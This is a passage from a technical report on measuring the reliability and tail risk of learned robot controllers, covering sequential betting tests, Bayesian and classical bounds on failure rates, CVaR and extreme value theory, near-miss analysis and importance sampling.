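
The stake $\xi_n$ lies between 0 and 1, and the method sets it using only earlier results. If the new controller is no better than the old one, the bracket averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. The probability that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every pair and stop when it reaches 20.

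With a fixed stake of 0.5, for example, a pair multiplies the score by 1.5 if only the new controller succeeds and halves it if only the old one does. Eight wins without a loss bring the score to 25.6. With one loss, it takes ten wins to reach at least that score.

The paper's main theorem describes the 5% as the probability that the new controller is no better, given that the test has declared it better. But Ville's inequality only limits the probability that the test will declare a controller better when it isn't. These two probabilities can differ widely if most of the changes a team tries are useless.

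The researchers applied these methods to the Toyota Research Institute's earlier runs. The totals below cover five tasks on real robots and five in simulation. If a method reached no decision on a task, its total includes all the runs for that task.

| Method | Real runs | Simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, success or failure only | 376 | 1,280 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit for subtasks | 286 | 598 |

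An older anytime-valid method needed only 260 real runs and 604 simulated ones when it used the same partial credit. Most of the extra saving over STEP therefore comes from partial credit rather than from N-SCORE itself. Partial credit also means that controllers are compared on their average progress through the task, and a controller can get further on average without finishing more often or behaving more safely.

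These tests compare controllers, and a controller can clearly beat its predecessor and still fail far too often. But the betting method also works for a single failure rate. To test whether a rate is below 1 in 100, the tester multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure. If the true rate is 1 in 100 or higher, the score again has no tendency to grow. It reaches 20 after 332 failure-free runs, or after 587 runs with one failure, compared with 299 and 473 for tests of fixed length. In exchange for the extra runs, the tester can continue after a failure without invalidating the result.

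Any valid method needs at least 299 runs to show with 95% confidence that a controller fails in less than 1% of runs. A controller that fails in exactly 1% of runs has a more than 5% chance of completing any smaller number of runs without a failure, so a test that accepted such a record would accept that controller too often.

### Where testing alone runs out

In a large fleet, even very rare failures happen often. A thousand arms, each completing 97 runs an hour, would have a one-in-a-million failure about every ten hours. Showing in advance that the failure rate is that low takes three million failure-free runs. Engineers in aviation and other fields faced this problem decades before learned robot controllers existed.

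In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three times as long, even if no copy failed.

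Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will survive another $t$ hours with probability

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

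After 1,000 failure-free hours, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will also be failure-free, but an observer can be 95% sure of only the next 53. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a target as extreme as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is not absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

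Driving has the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence.

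Fixing each fault found and extrapolating the improvement may not shorten the test to a practical length. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as its programmers removed faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would take 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run without failure can give confidence that it hasn't. This problem is worse for learned controllers because retraining can change a robot's behaviour in scenes unrelated to the original failure.

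Another shortcut is to multiply two modest failure rates, which is valid only if the two failures are independent. Suppose a controller behaves dangerously in 1 run in 1,000, and a separate safety monitor misses 1 dangerous movement in 1,000. If they fail independently, the combined rate is one in a million, and a tester could check each part with a few thousand trials. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately built programs tend to fail together because some inputs are harder than others, so a failure by one program is a sign that the input is hard. Poor light, for example, could easily confuse both a robot's controller and its monitor. If the monitor misses 1 in 10 of the movements that the controller gets dangerously wrong, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000.

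According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for safety software but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very lowest failure rates.

Testing can still be feasible for more modest claims. Ten arms could complete the 29,956 runs for a 1-in-10,000 claim in 31 hours of continuous work, if they never failed and someone kept supplying new scenes. For a 1-in-a-million claim, the same arms would need more than four months, and any retraining in that time would mean starting the runs again. Importance sampling is meant to reduce the number of runs by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur.

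### Letting earlier evidence count

Testers usually know something about a robot before its first run, from design reviews, simulations and experience with similar machines. Bayesians reply to the argument above that this evidence should count, and that strong evidence can reduce the number of runs needed.

Such evidence is hard to turn into a prior. A full Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has detailed beliefs about the difference between one failure in 300 million and one in 400 million. Picking a convenient curve adds assumptions that no evidence supports, and when the test contains few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs much less information. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for autonomous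 vehicles in which the assessor states a confidence $\theta$ that the true failure rate is no higher than an engineering target $\epsilon$, and a lower limit that no real system could beat, because tyres burst and hardware breaks. Infinitely many priors fit those statements, and CBI uses whichever one gives the least favourable conclusion.

For a failure-free test of a claim $p$ that is weaker than the target, the least favourable prior puts probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$ and the rest just above $p$. After $n$ runs, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below $p$ is then at least

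$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Each successful run makes it a little less likely that the safety claim is false. A 95% confidence reached this way is the probability that the claim is true, given the prior, whereas the 95% in a Clopper–Pearson bound describes how often the method gives correct bounds. People use both figures for the same decisions.

Zhao and colleagues considered the claim that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to support this claim. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the vehicle is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

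The same formula applies to robots. The next table is for the claim that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 fails, with an engineering target of 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the target has been met | Failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row is uncomfortable because an assessor who starts out 95% confident doesn't need to test at all. CBI requires fewer runs than the classical 2,995 only when the prior confidence is above about 56%, and in those cases much of the final confidence comes from the prior rather than the test runs.

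A single failure can also undo most of the benefit. With 90% prior confidence and a lower limit of one failure in a billion runs, one observed failure raises the requirement from 830 runs to about 14,600, three times the 4,740 that Clopper–Pearson needs. This happens because the least favourable prior now places a good controller's failure rate at the lower limit, where a failure would be almost impossible. If the assessor sets the lower limit at one in a million instead, the requirement falls to about 7,650. So after a failure, the requirement depends heavily on a lower limit that no feasible test could check. Zhao and colleagues defend this severity on public safety grounds. It does reflect how little the stated beliefs imply, but an assessor who expects occasional failures would do better to justify a more detailed prior before testing starts.

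No amount of failure-free testing will support a claim stronger than the target itself, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates.

Software updates also weaken the evidence. Suppose a vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in the driving example, and the manufacturer then updates its software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles still count in full. At 99% certainty, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs 170 million, more than the original test, because the assessor has only a loose link to the old version instead of strong confidence in the design.

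One possible source of 90% prior confidence is the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose method has succeeded in all of $n$ earlier projects. For an observer who starts from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so reaching 90% takes eight successes in eight projects. For the robot claim above, this would mean eight comparable controllers that had each shown a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 failure-free runs per controller. Earlier versions of the same controller may not help. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers it probably infeasible to base confidence in a machine-learning component on data from previous versions, because engineers can't explain the models well enough.

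Zhao and colleagues suggest a more promising source of prior confidence. Many vehicles have a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, and engineers may be able to verify it by conventional methods if it contains no machine learning. A robot arm could have a comparable limit on speed or force. High prior confidence is easier to defend for a small, fixed program like this than for a neural network, but it covers only the dangers that the program can prevent. A force limit won't stop a robot from putting a knife where a child can reach it.

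Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extended CBI to logs that show when a safety monitor made a mistake but not whether it intervened needlessly or missed a real danger. They found that assessors who try to use such logs conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Many robot tests lose the same kind of detail because they record only whether the task succeeded. Evaluators who want to make a safety claim later need to record at the time whether a failed run ended with a motionless arm or a collision.

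## How can rare but severe outcomes be measured?

A failure rate counts a scratched table and a broken finger equally. To account for severity, testers can score the severity of each run and average the scores of the worst few per cent. Those runs are the least likely to appear in a test, so estimating the average requires either a very large number of runs or an assumption about the severity of unobserved outcomes.

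### Giving each run a cost

Each run can be given a severity score that rises with the harm done. The score could be the highest force the arm applied to anything, the repair bill for damaged objects, or a value that increases as the arm passes closer to a person. The choice affects which runs rank as the worst. Peak force ranks a short, hard blow above a long, gentle push, but force added up over the whole run can reverse that order.

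*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) proposes expressing costs in money, so that repairs, delays and accidents add up to one figure with a clear meaning. This requires someone to put a price on an injury. Testers who would rather not do that can measure force, distance and damage separately, but then they have no agreed way to weigh one against another.

### Two controllers with the same average cost

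Suppose 10% of controller A's runs have a severity of 1, and 1% of controller B's runs have a severity of 10. All their other runs have a severity of 0, so both controllers average 0.1 per run.

Two measures describe the expensive end of the distribution. Value at risk (VaR) is a percentile. The VaR at the 99th percentile, for example, is the lowest cost that at least 99% of runs do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst stated fraction of runs. If $q(u)$ is the cost at percentile $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the CVaR for the worst fraction $\alpha$ is

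$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} q(u)\,du.$$

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs with any cost | 10% | 1% |
| Average cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| VaR, 99th percentile | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | 1 | 10 |
| Chance that 100 runs show no cost at all | 0.003% | 37% |

B looks ten times safer than A when judged by failure rate, and perfect when judged by the 99th percentile. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen fraction of the worst runs, shows how severe B's bad outcomes are only if that fraction is small enough. Over the worst 10% of runs, B's bad outcomes are averaged with nine times as many harmless ones. More than a third of 100-run tests would contain no bad outcome from B, and B would look better than A on every measure in those tests.

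Papers define $\alpha$ differently. Majumdar and Pavone use it for the size of the bad tail, as in the formula above, so $\text{CVaR}_{0.01}$ covers the worst 1%. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) uses it for the percentile where the tail begins, so the same quantity is $\text{CVaR}_{0.99}$. A reader who confuses the two could mistake an average over the worst 99% of runs for an average over the worst 1%. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) measures a safety margin instead of a cost, so its CVaR averages the lowest values.

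### The case for CVaR

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's costs. They propose six rules for a sensible deposit. One is that a controller that costs at least as much as another in every circumstance needs at least as large a deposit. Another is that two robots together never need more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

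Some popular measures break these rules. Roboticists often add the variance of the cost to its average, which penalises unpredictability. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, depending on the disturbance it meets, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 under the same disturbances. The second controller's cost is never lower than the first's, but this measure rates it as better because its costs vary less.

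VaR breaks the rule about two robots. Controller B's 99th-percentile cost is zero, so a deposit based on VaR would also be zero. If two independent robots each complete one run with B, the chance of at least one bad outcome is 1.99%, so the 99th percentile of their combined cost is 10. VaR also doesn't measure how large costs are beyond the chosen percentile. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, VaR ranks a controller with a 20% chance of costing 10 billion slightly better than one that never costs more than 3.

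CVaR satisfies all six rules. In 2014, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. But the average and the worst possible cost also satisfy the rules. Every measure that satisfies them is a weighted mixture of CVaRs for different fractions. The rules therefore don't determine whether to look at the worst 10% or the worst 1%, and the comparison between A and B depended on that choice.

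CVaR is also still an average, so a controller with a loss of 1,000 in one run in 10,000 has the same CVaR over the worst 1% as controller B. Many people would nevertheless consider a rare disaster worse than a hundred smaller accidents.

Majumdar and Pavone themselves raise further objections. The rule about two robots assumes that risks can be spread, which makes little sense for a humanoid that must keep its torso upright while keeping its gaze on a target. CVaR can also be inconsistent over time, because a plan may exceed the risk limit before the first step yet meet it in every situation that step could lead to. Applying a risk measure afresh at each step removes the inconsistency, but the result is harder to interpret. The inconsistency matters mainly for robots that use CVaR to plan, and much less for a tester summarising completed runs.

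### What a limited number of runs can guarantee

If a tester scores 59 independent runs by severity, the highest score is at or above the 95th percentile with 95% confidence. Each run has at most a 95% chance of scoring below that percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is at most $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8%. For the 99th percentile, the tester needs 299 runs. A failure-free test of a 1% failure rate needs the same number, because the calculation is the same when a run at or above the percentile counts as a failure. These bounds hold for any distribution of scores.

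No such bound exists for CVaR unless the tester knows a maximum cost. However many harmless runs a test contains, a disaster could still occur too rarely to show up and be expensive enough to push the average of the tail to any height. With a known maximum $c_{\max}$, Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, write the upper bound as a weighted average,

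$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,c_{\max} + \Bigl(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Bigr)\,\widehat{C}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $\delta$ is the allowed error (0.05 for 95% confidence) and $\widehat{C}_{\alpha-\varepsilon}$ is the average of the worst $\alpha-\varepsilon$ of the observed costs. In effect, the formula assigns the maximum cost to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all runs. The bound is below the maximum cost only when $\varepsilon$ is less than $\alpha$, which requires about 150 runs for the worst 10% and 15,000 for the worst 1%.

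Like the earlier bound on run scores, this formula uses the margin $\varepsilon$ and is needlessly loose when costly runs are rare. If 1,000 runs all have zero cost and the maximum possible cost is 100, the formula gives a bound of 39 on the average cost of the worst 10% of runs. Counting the runs with any cost gives a bound of 3, because fewer than 0.3% of runs can have any cost.

Finding a maximum is easier for some measures of severity than for others. An arm's motors limit how hard it can push, but nothing similar limits the damage from a dropped pan of hot oil. Testers can cap the recorded severity at some value, but the bound then applies only to the capped values and excludes any harm above the cap.

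### Bounds from simulated runs

*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2024) applies both kinds of bound to simulated robots. It treats the simulator as a random-number generator that produces one performance score per run, so the method works equally well for simple and complicated robots. The method assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator reproduces reality exactly.

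Researchers tested the bounds on several simulated walking and swimming robots. Each bound used 100 runs and had a stated confidence of 80%, and the calculation was repeated 1,000 times. Every bound held in at least 80% of the repetitions. The bounds for percentiles and failure probabilities were close to the true values, while those for the average and CVaR were loose. The test was mild because it looked at the 70th percentile and the worst 30% of runs, far from the rare events that matter for safety. The robots also followed fixed sequences of movements from random starting states, so the experiments did not test controllers that sample their actions, although the mathematics covers them.

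In another experiment, a simulated hand had to turn over an egg whose weight and friction were uncertain. The researchers computed a bound for each of 20 movement plans from 30 runs and chose the plan with the lowest bound. That bound held less than 80% of the time, because the lowest of 20 bounds is often low by chance. Computing each bound at 98.9% confidence corrected this.

The method can also allow for a simulator whose error has a known limit. If the simulator overstates the share of runs below any given cost by at most 4 percentage points, a bound on the simulated 99th percentile is also a bound on the real 95th, but the tester needs 299 runs instead of 59. If the error could be 5 points, simulated runs alone can't bound the real 95th percentile.

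### The worst ten runs in a hundred

Safe robot learning methods usually limit the average cost. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) examined the worst runs of controllers trained this way. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which each run lasts up to 1,000 time steps. The cost counts violations at each step, such as entering a hazard or moving too fast, and the budget is 25 per run. They ran each trained controller 100 times and averaged the ten highest costs to estimate its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost of the worst 10% of runs.

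On three navigation tasks, controllers from five standard training methods had average costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget in their worst tenth of runs. Only one of the nine combinations of method and task kept its overall average cost within the budget, at 19, and its worst tenth averaged 139. The gap between the average and the worst tenth is clearer on a separate pushing task, where the average cost was 8 and the worst tenth averaged 76.

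When the researchers raised the penalties in navigation, the controllers largely stopped doing the task, and the worst tenth of runs stayed far over budget. In simulated running and hopping, several methods kept the worst tenth within budget while still performing well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a controller can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. This fits their results, but the tail was controllable in every locomotion task and no navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

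Their results also include a real pair of controllers like A and B. The first, trained with one hazard in the scene, stayed within budget in 90% of runs, and the second, trained with two hazards, did so in 94%. A pass-or-fail test would favour the second, even though its worst tenth of runs averaged 116, compared with 41 for the first. Only six of the second controller's 100 runs went over budget, so those six must have averaged at least 177.

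Ten runs are a small sample of the tail. Controller B's true CVaR over the worst 10% is 1, but Tetteh and Fleming's method would estimate it as 0 in 37% of tests, 1 in another 37%, and 2 or more in the remaining 26%. In the running task, one training method produced controllers with no violations in any of their 100 test runs. A controller that broke the speed limit at all 1,000 steps in 2.95% of its runs would still have a 5% chance of such a result, and its worst tenth would average 295 violations. Without an assumption about the tail, no valid 95% upper bound on that average can therefore be lower than 295. To show at the same confidence level that the worst tenth is within the budget of 25, the tester would need about 1,200 runs without a violation.

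The controllers did not sample their actions in these tests, so the variation came from the starting conditions. A generative controller would add variation of its own. The cost measures how long a violation lasts, not how serious it is, so a long, harmless violation counts for more than a brief, dangerous one.

### Estimating costs beyond the observed range

Extreme value theory replaces some of the missing runs with an assumption about the shape of the tail. For most common distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. Among runs with a cost above the threshold $u$, the share that exceeds it by more than $y$ is then

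$$\Bigl(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Bigr)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ describes how far costs typically extend beyond the threshold, and the shape $\xi$ describes how quickly the tail thins out. If $\xi$ is negative, costs have a maximum. If $\xi$ is zero, the tail falls off exponentially, and if it is positive, very high costs are more common. If $\xi$ is 1 or above, the tail is so heavy that CVaR is infinite.

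The tester chooses a threshold, fits $\sigma$ and $\xi$ to the runs above it, and extends the curve to higher costs. If a share $p_u$ of runs exceeds the threshold, the formulas that Troop and colleagues give for the worst fraction $\alpha$ become

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{p_u}{\alpha}\Bigr)^{\xi}-1\Bigr], \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac{\text{VaR}_\alpha+\sigma-\xi u}{1-\xi}.$$

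Suppose the peak contact force exceeds 100 newtons in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the fitted scale is 20 newtons. The table shows what three different shapes imply for the worst run in 10,000. (For a shape of zero, the first formula becomes a logarithm.)

| Shape $\xi$ | Force exceeded in 1 run in 10,000 | Average force in the worst 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 171 N | 176 N |
| 0 | 224 N | 244 N |
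| 0.2 | 347 N | 433 N |

With only 50 runs above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.14, so a fitted value of zero would be compatible with all three rows. Yet the rows differ in the danger they imply, since an arm that looks harmless in one could injure someone in another.

A lower threshold provides more data but biases the estimate by including mild runs that don't follow the curve. Troop and colleagues derive a correction for this bias in heavy-tailed data, so analysts can use a lower threshold. Researchers also use the theory in training. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to model the extreme costs that a limit on the average doesn't capture. The best threshold can change as the controller learns, and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), a study of financial hedging, points out that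 choosing it by hand each time is impractical.

### Learning from near misses

When no run has caused harm, testers can still measure how close each one came. Traffic engineers often use time to collision, the seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. They reverse its sign so that higher values are more dangerous, fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest ones, and calculate the probability of reaching zero, when a crash occurs. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a count of near misses does not show how likely a crash is without this last step. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) uses a different branch of extreme value theory, which models the most extreme value in each block of data instead of all values above a threshold. It treats each pair of vehicles in a near miss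 as a block, takes their shortest time to collision from the sensor data of Waymo's self-driving cars, and estimates the risk of a crash within the next few seconds.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, compared crash frequencies predicted from simulated near misses with real crashes. They simulated five hours of traffic at each of five junctions in Leeds, once with drivers that followed simple rules and once with drivers that a neural network had learned from real traffic. Near misses between the learned drivers gave crash frequencies in line with police records from 2021 to 2023, but those between the rule-based drivers gave no meaningful prediction.

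The learned drivers also crashed sometimes in simulation, but directly counting those crashes was a poor way to predict how often real ones happen. The researchers had expected this because the drivers learned from recordings of real traffic, which contain many near misses but hardly any crashes. A simulator can therefore be realistic enough for studying near misses and still produce unrealistic crashes.

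Agreement with the police records is encouraging but an imprecise test. For a junction with six crashes in three years, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is 0.7 to 4.4 a year, so quite different predictions would all agree with the record.

For a robot arm, a similar measure could be the time until the gripper would touch a person's hand. Developers of a new controller usually have no accident record to check the extrapolation against. They also need a measure that keeps rising until the injury occurs. Distance to a hand is a poor measure of danger if the robot is supposed to touch the person, as when helping someone dress.

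### When severe failures have a different cause

Extrapolation works only if severe outcomes are more extreme versions of mild ones. If an arm often presses a little too hard on plates, those incidents provide plenty of data about excessive force, but they can't predict how often the arm will mistake a person's hand for a dishcloth. A force limiter causes the same difficulty. As long as it works, the recorded forces stay below its limit, so they contain no information about how often the limiter itself will fail.

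*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated grid where a program must reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps, and the rest contain none. A test on 96 layouts has an 87% chance of including no layout with traps, while 1,920 layouts in later use would include about three with traps. The forecasting method gives each layout a risk score, fits a straight line to the highest scores on a logarithmic scale of rarity, and extends the line to rarer cases. If the test includes no layouts with traps, the line is fitted only to ordinary layouts and the forecast can be far too low.

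Schwarzer and Niekum distinguish three sources of error in the forecast. A missing kind of danger always lowers the forecast. Random noise in the highest scores makes it too high on average with their usual settings, and a tail that curves away from the line can make it too high or too low. They tested the method on eleven language models, using real user prompts marked as toxic and scoring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for all eleven.

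Their remedy is to train the program itself to make the forecast more accurate. In the grid, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, although ordinary training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. The method needs large training sets that include the rare layouts, so it can't help with a danger that nobody has thought to include.

A curve that fits the mild failures well does not justify lowering the upper limit on the rate of severe failures that have not yet been seen. After 1,000 runs without a severe failure, up to 0.3% of runs could still end in one through a cause separate from that of the mild failures. Testers who suspect such a cause can stage the scenes that might trigger it, because ordinary runs will seldom include them.

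## Can rare failures be measured without millions of runs?

Rare failures can be measured without millions of runs if testers know which conditions cause them and how often those conditions occur in use. Testers can then run the dangerous conditions far more often than they occur and correct for this when calculating the failure rate. In the example below, this reduces the number of runs from a million to 1,900. The reduction applies only to failures that the testers suspect. The same test will usually miss an equally common failure that occurs under other conditions, and the calculated margin of error will still be small. Most of these methods also need a simulator, and their results are only as accurate as the simulator.

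### Counting each failure at its true frequency

The overall failure rate averages the scenes' failure probabilities $p(s)$, weighted by their shares of use $w(s)$. Suppose a tester draws scenes with different shares $q(s)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q(s)$ leaves the rate unchanged:

$$p=\sum_s w(s)\,p(s)=\sum_s q(s)\,\frac{w(s)}{q(s)}\,p(s).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the runs the tester actually makes, with each failure multiplied by $W = w(s)/q(s)$, its importance weight. The estimate from $n$ runs is

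$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i F_i,$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't. This is importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true rate, as long as the tester gives some share of runs to every scene where the controller can fail.

If a glass stands at the edge of the table in one run out of 1,000, and the controller fails in 10% of those runs and no others, its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) defines a rare failure in the same way, as a rare input combined with an uncommon outcome.

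Plain sampling needs about a million runs to measure this rate with a standard error of 10%. Now let the tester put the glass at the edge in half of all runs. Each failure there has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. A run therefore contributes 0.002 with probability 0.05 and otherwise contributes nothing, which averages 0.0001 as it should. The variance of one run's contribution is

$$0.05\times 0.002^2-0.0001^2=1.9\times10^{-7},$$

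or 19 times the square of the average. With $n$ runs, the relative standard error is $\sqrt{19/n}$, which falls to 10% at 1,900 runs. Both tests see about 100 failures, but plain sampling spends 99.9% of its runs on scenes where nothing goes wrong.

The 1,900 runs measure only the 10% failure rate when the glass is at the edge. The 1 in 1,000 frequency of that placement has to be estimated from other data. If the true frequency is 3 in 1,000, the estimated overall failure rate will be three times too low, however long the test is. Measuring the frequency to within 10% takes about 100,000 records of ordinary scenes. Collecting them may still be easier than testing, because recording where people leave their glasses doesn't require running the new controller.

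### A failure nobody suspected

Now suppose the controller has another fault, spread across the ordinary scenes, that also causes a failure in 1 run out of 10,000. The true failure rate is then 2 in 10,000. The tester doesn't know about this fault and makes the same 1,900 runs, 950 of them in ordinary scenes. On average, those 950 runs will contain 0.095 failures from this fault.

| Unsuspected failures in the test | Probability | Reported rate (true rate: 2 in 10,000) |
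|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| One | 9% | about 11.5 in 10,000 |
| Two or more | 0.4% | 22 in 10,000 or higher |

The estimate is still unbiased, but no single test gives a result close to the truth. Nine times out of ten, the tester reports half the true rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000. The tester cannot tell from the data that this interval is wrong, because it comes from the same runs that missed the fault. In the other tests, a single failure with a weight of about 2 dominates the result, and the tester may dismiss it as an outlier.

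This design needs about 500,000 runs to measure the combined rate to within 10%, the same as plain sampling. The 950 ordinary runs without a failure show only that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs fail. Ruling out an unsuspected failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 ordinary runs, however thoroughly the tester has studied the glass.

### A bound for weighted runs

The usual confidence bounds for counts of failures don't apply when failures have different weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one that does. They draw a share $a$ of the runs from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from ordinary operating conditions. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. Because ordinary conditions always supply at least $1-a$ of the sampling probability, no weight can exceed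 $W_{\max}=1/(1-a)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true failure rate is then no higher than

$$\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\,W_{\max},$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The middle term is small when the suspected failures are the only ones in the data. The last term allows for failures that the test may have missed, and it shrinks only as the number of runs grows.

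For the 1,900 runs in the example, half of them aimed at the glass, the 95% bound is 0.92%, about 90 times the estimate. The formula is loose for a test this small. If the tester fixes the number of runs in each half beforehand, bounds the two halves separately and adds the results, the total is about 0.4%. Almost all of that comes from the ordinary scenes, so the extra runs aimed at the glass have hardly improved the safety claim.

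Dietrich and colleagues tested their weighted bound in two simulations. In the first, a car had to brake behind another, and the search had mapped the narrow region of dangerous starting conditions well. The weighted bound approached the true failure rate of 0.85% much faster than the ordinary binomial bound did. In the second, a quadrotor drone had a failure rate of about 1.37%. The search missed some of the failures, and the researchers aimed only 15% of the runs at the suspected region. After a million runs, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the binomial bound 1.43%, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error. The method still helped when the search was imperfect, but only slightly, and both failure rates were about a hundred times higher than the one in the glass example.

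### Tilting the controller's own noise

Some failures depend on the noise a controller draws as well as on the scene. Testers can also draw unfavourable noise more often, because they know its distribution, which is a standard Gaussian in the flow-matching controllers that *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes. They can calculate the weight from the probability of the noise, using a textbook formula, without calculating the probability of the finished movement, which may be difficult.

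Suppose the tester adds a fixed vector $m$ to the Gaussian noise, which statisticians call tilting the distribution. If the controller receives the noise $z$, the weight for that draw is $\exp(\lVert m\rVert^2/2 - m\cdot z)$. A run contains many draws, and its weight is the product of theirs:

$$W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\lVert m\rVert^2-m\cdot z_t\right).$$

These weights average 1, but their average square is $\exp(T\lVert m\rVert^2)$, which grows exponentially with the number of draws $T$. The effective sample size, $(\sum W_i)^2/\sum W_i^2$, is a common measure of how much precision is lost to uneven weights, and it equals the number of runs when all weights are the same. The table uses a shift of length 0.5, which moves the noise by half a standard deviation in one direction.

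| Noise draws per run | Average squared weight | Approximate effective size of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 780 |
| 10 | 12 | 82 |
| 100 | 72 billion | less than one run |

Cowling's successful runs with π0.5 are close to the second row, and a controller that draws new noise every five time steps would be close to the third. The effective sample size is only a rough guide, because a rate estimate uses only the weights of failing runs. Those weights are small and similar when the tilt is aimed well, as they were for the glass. If the tilt is aimed badly, the answer depends on a few runs with enormous weights, and most tests won't include any of them.

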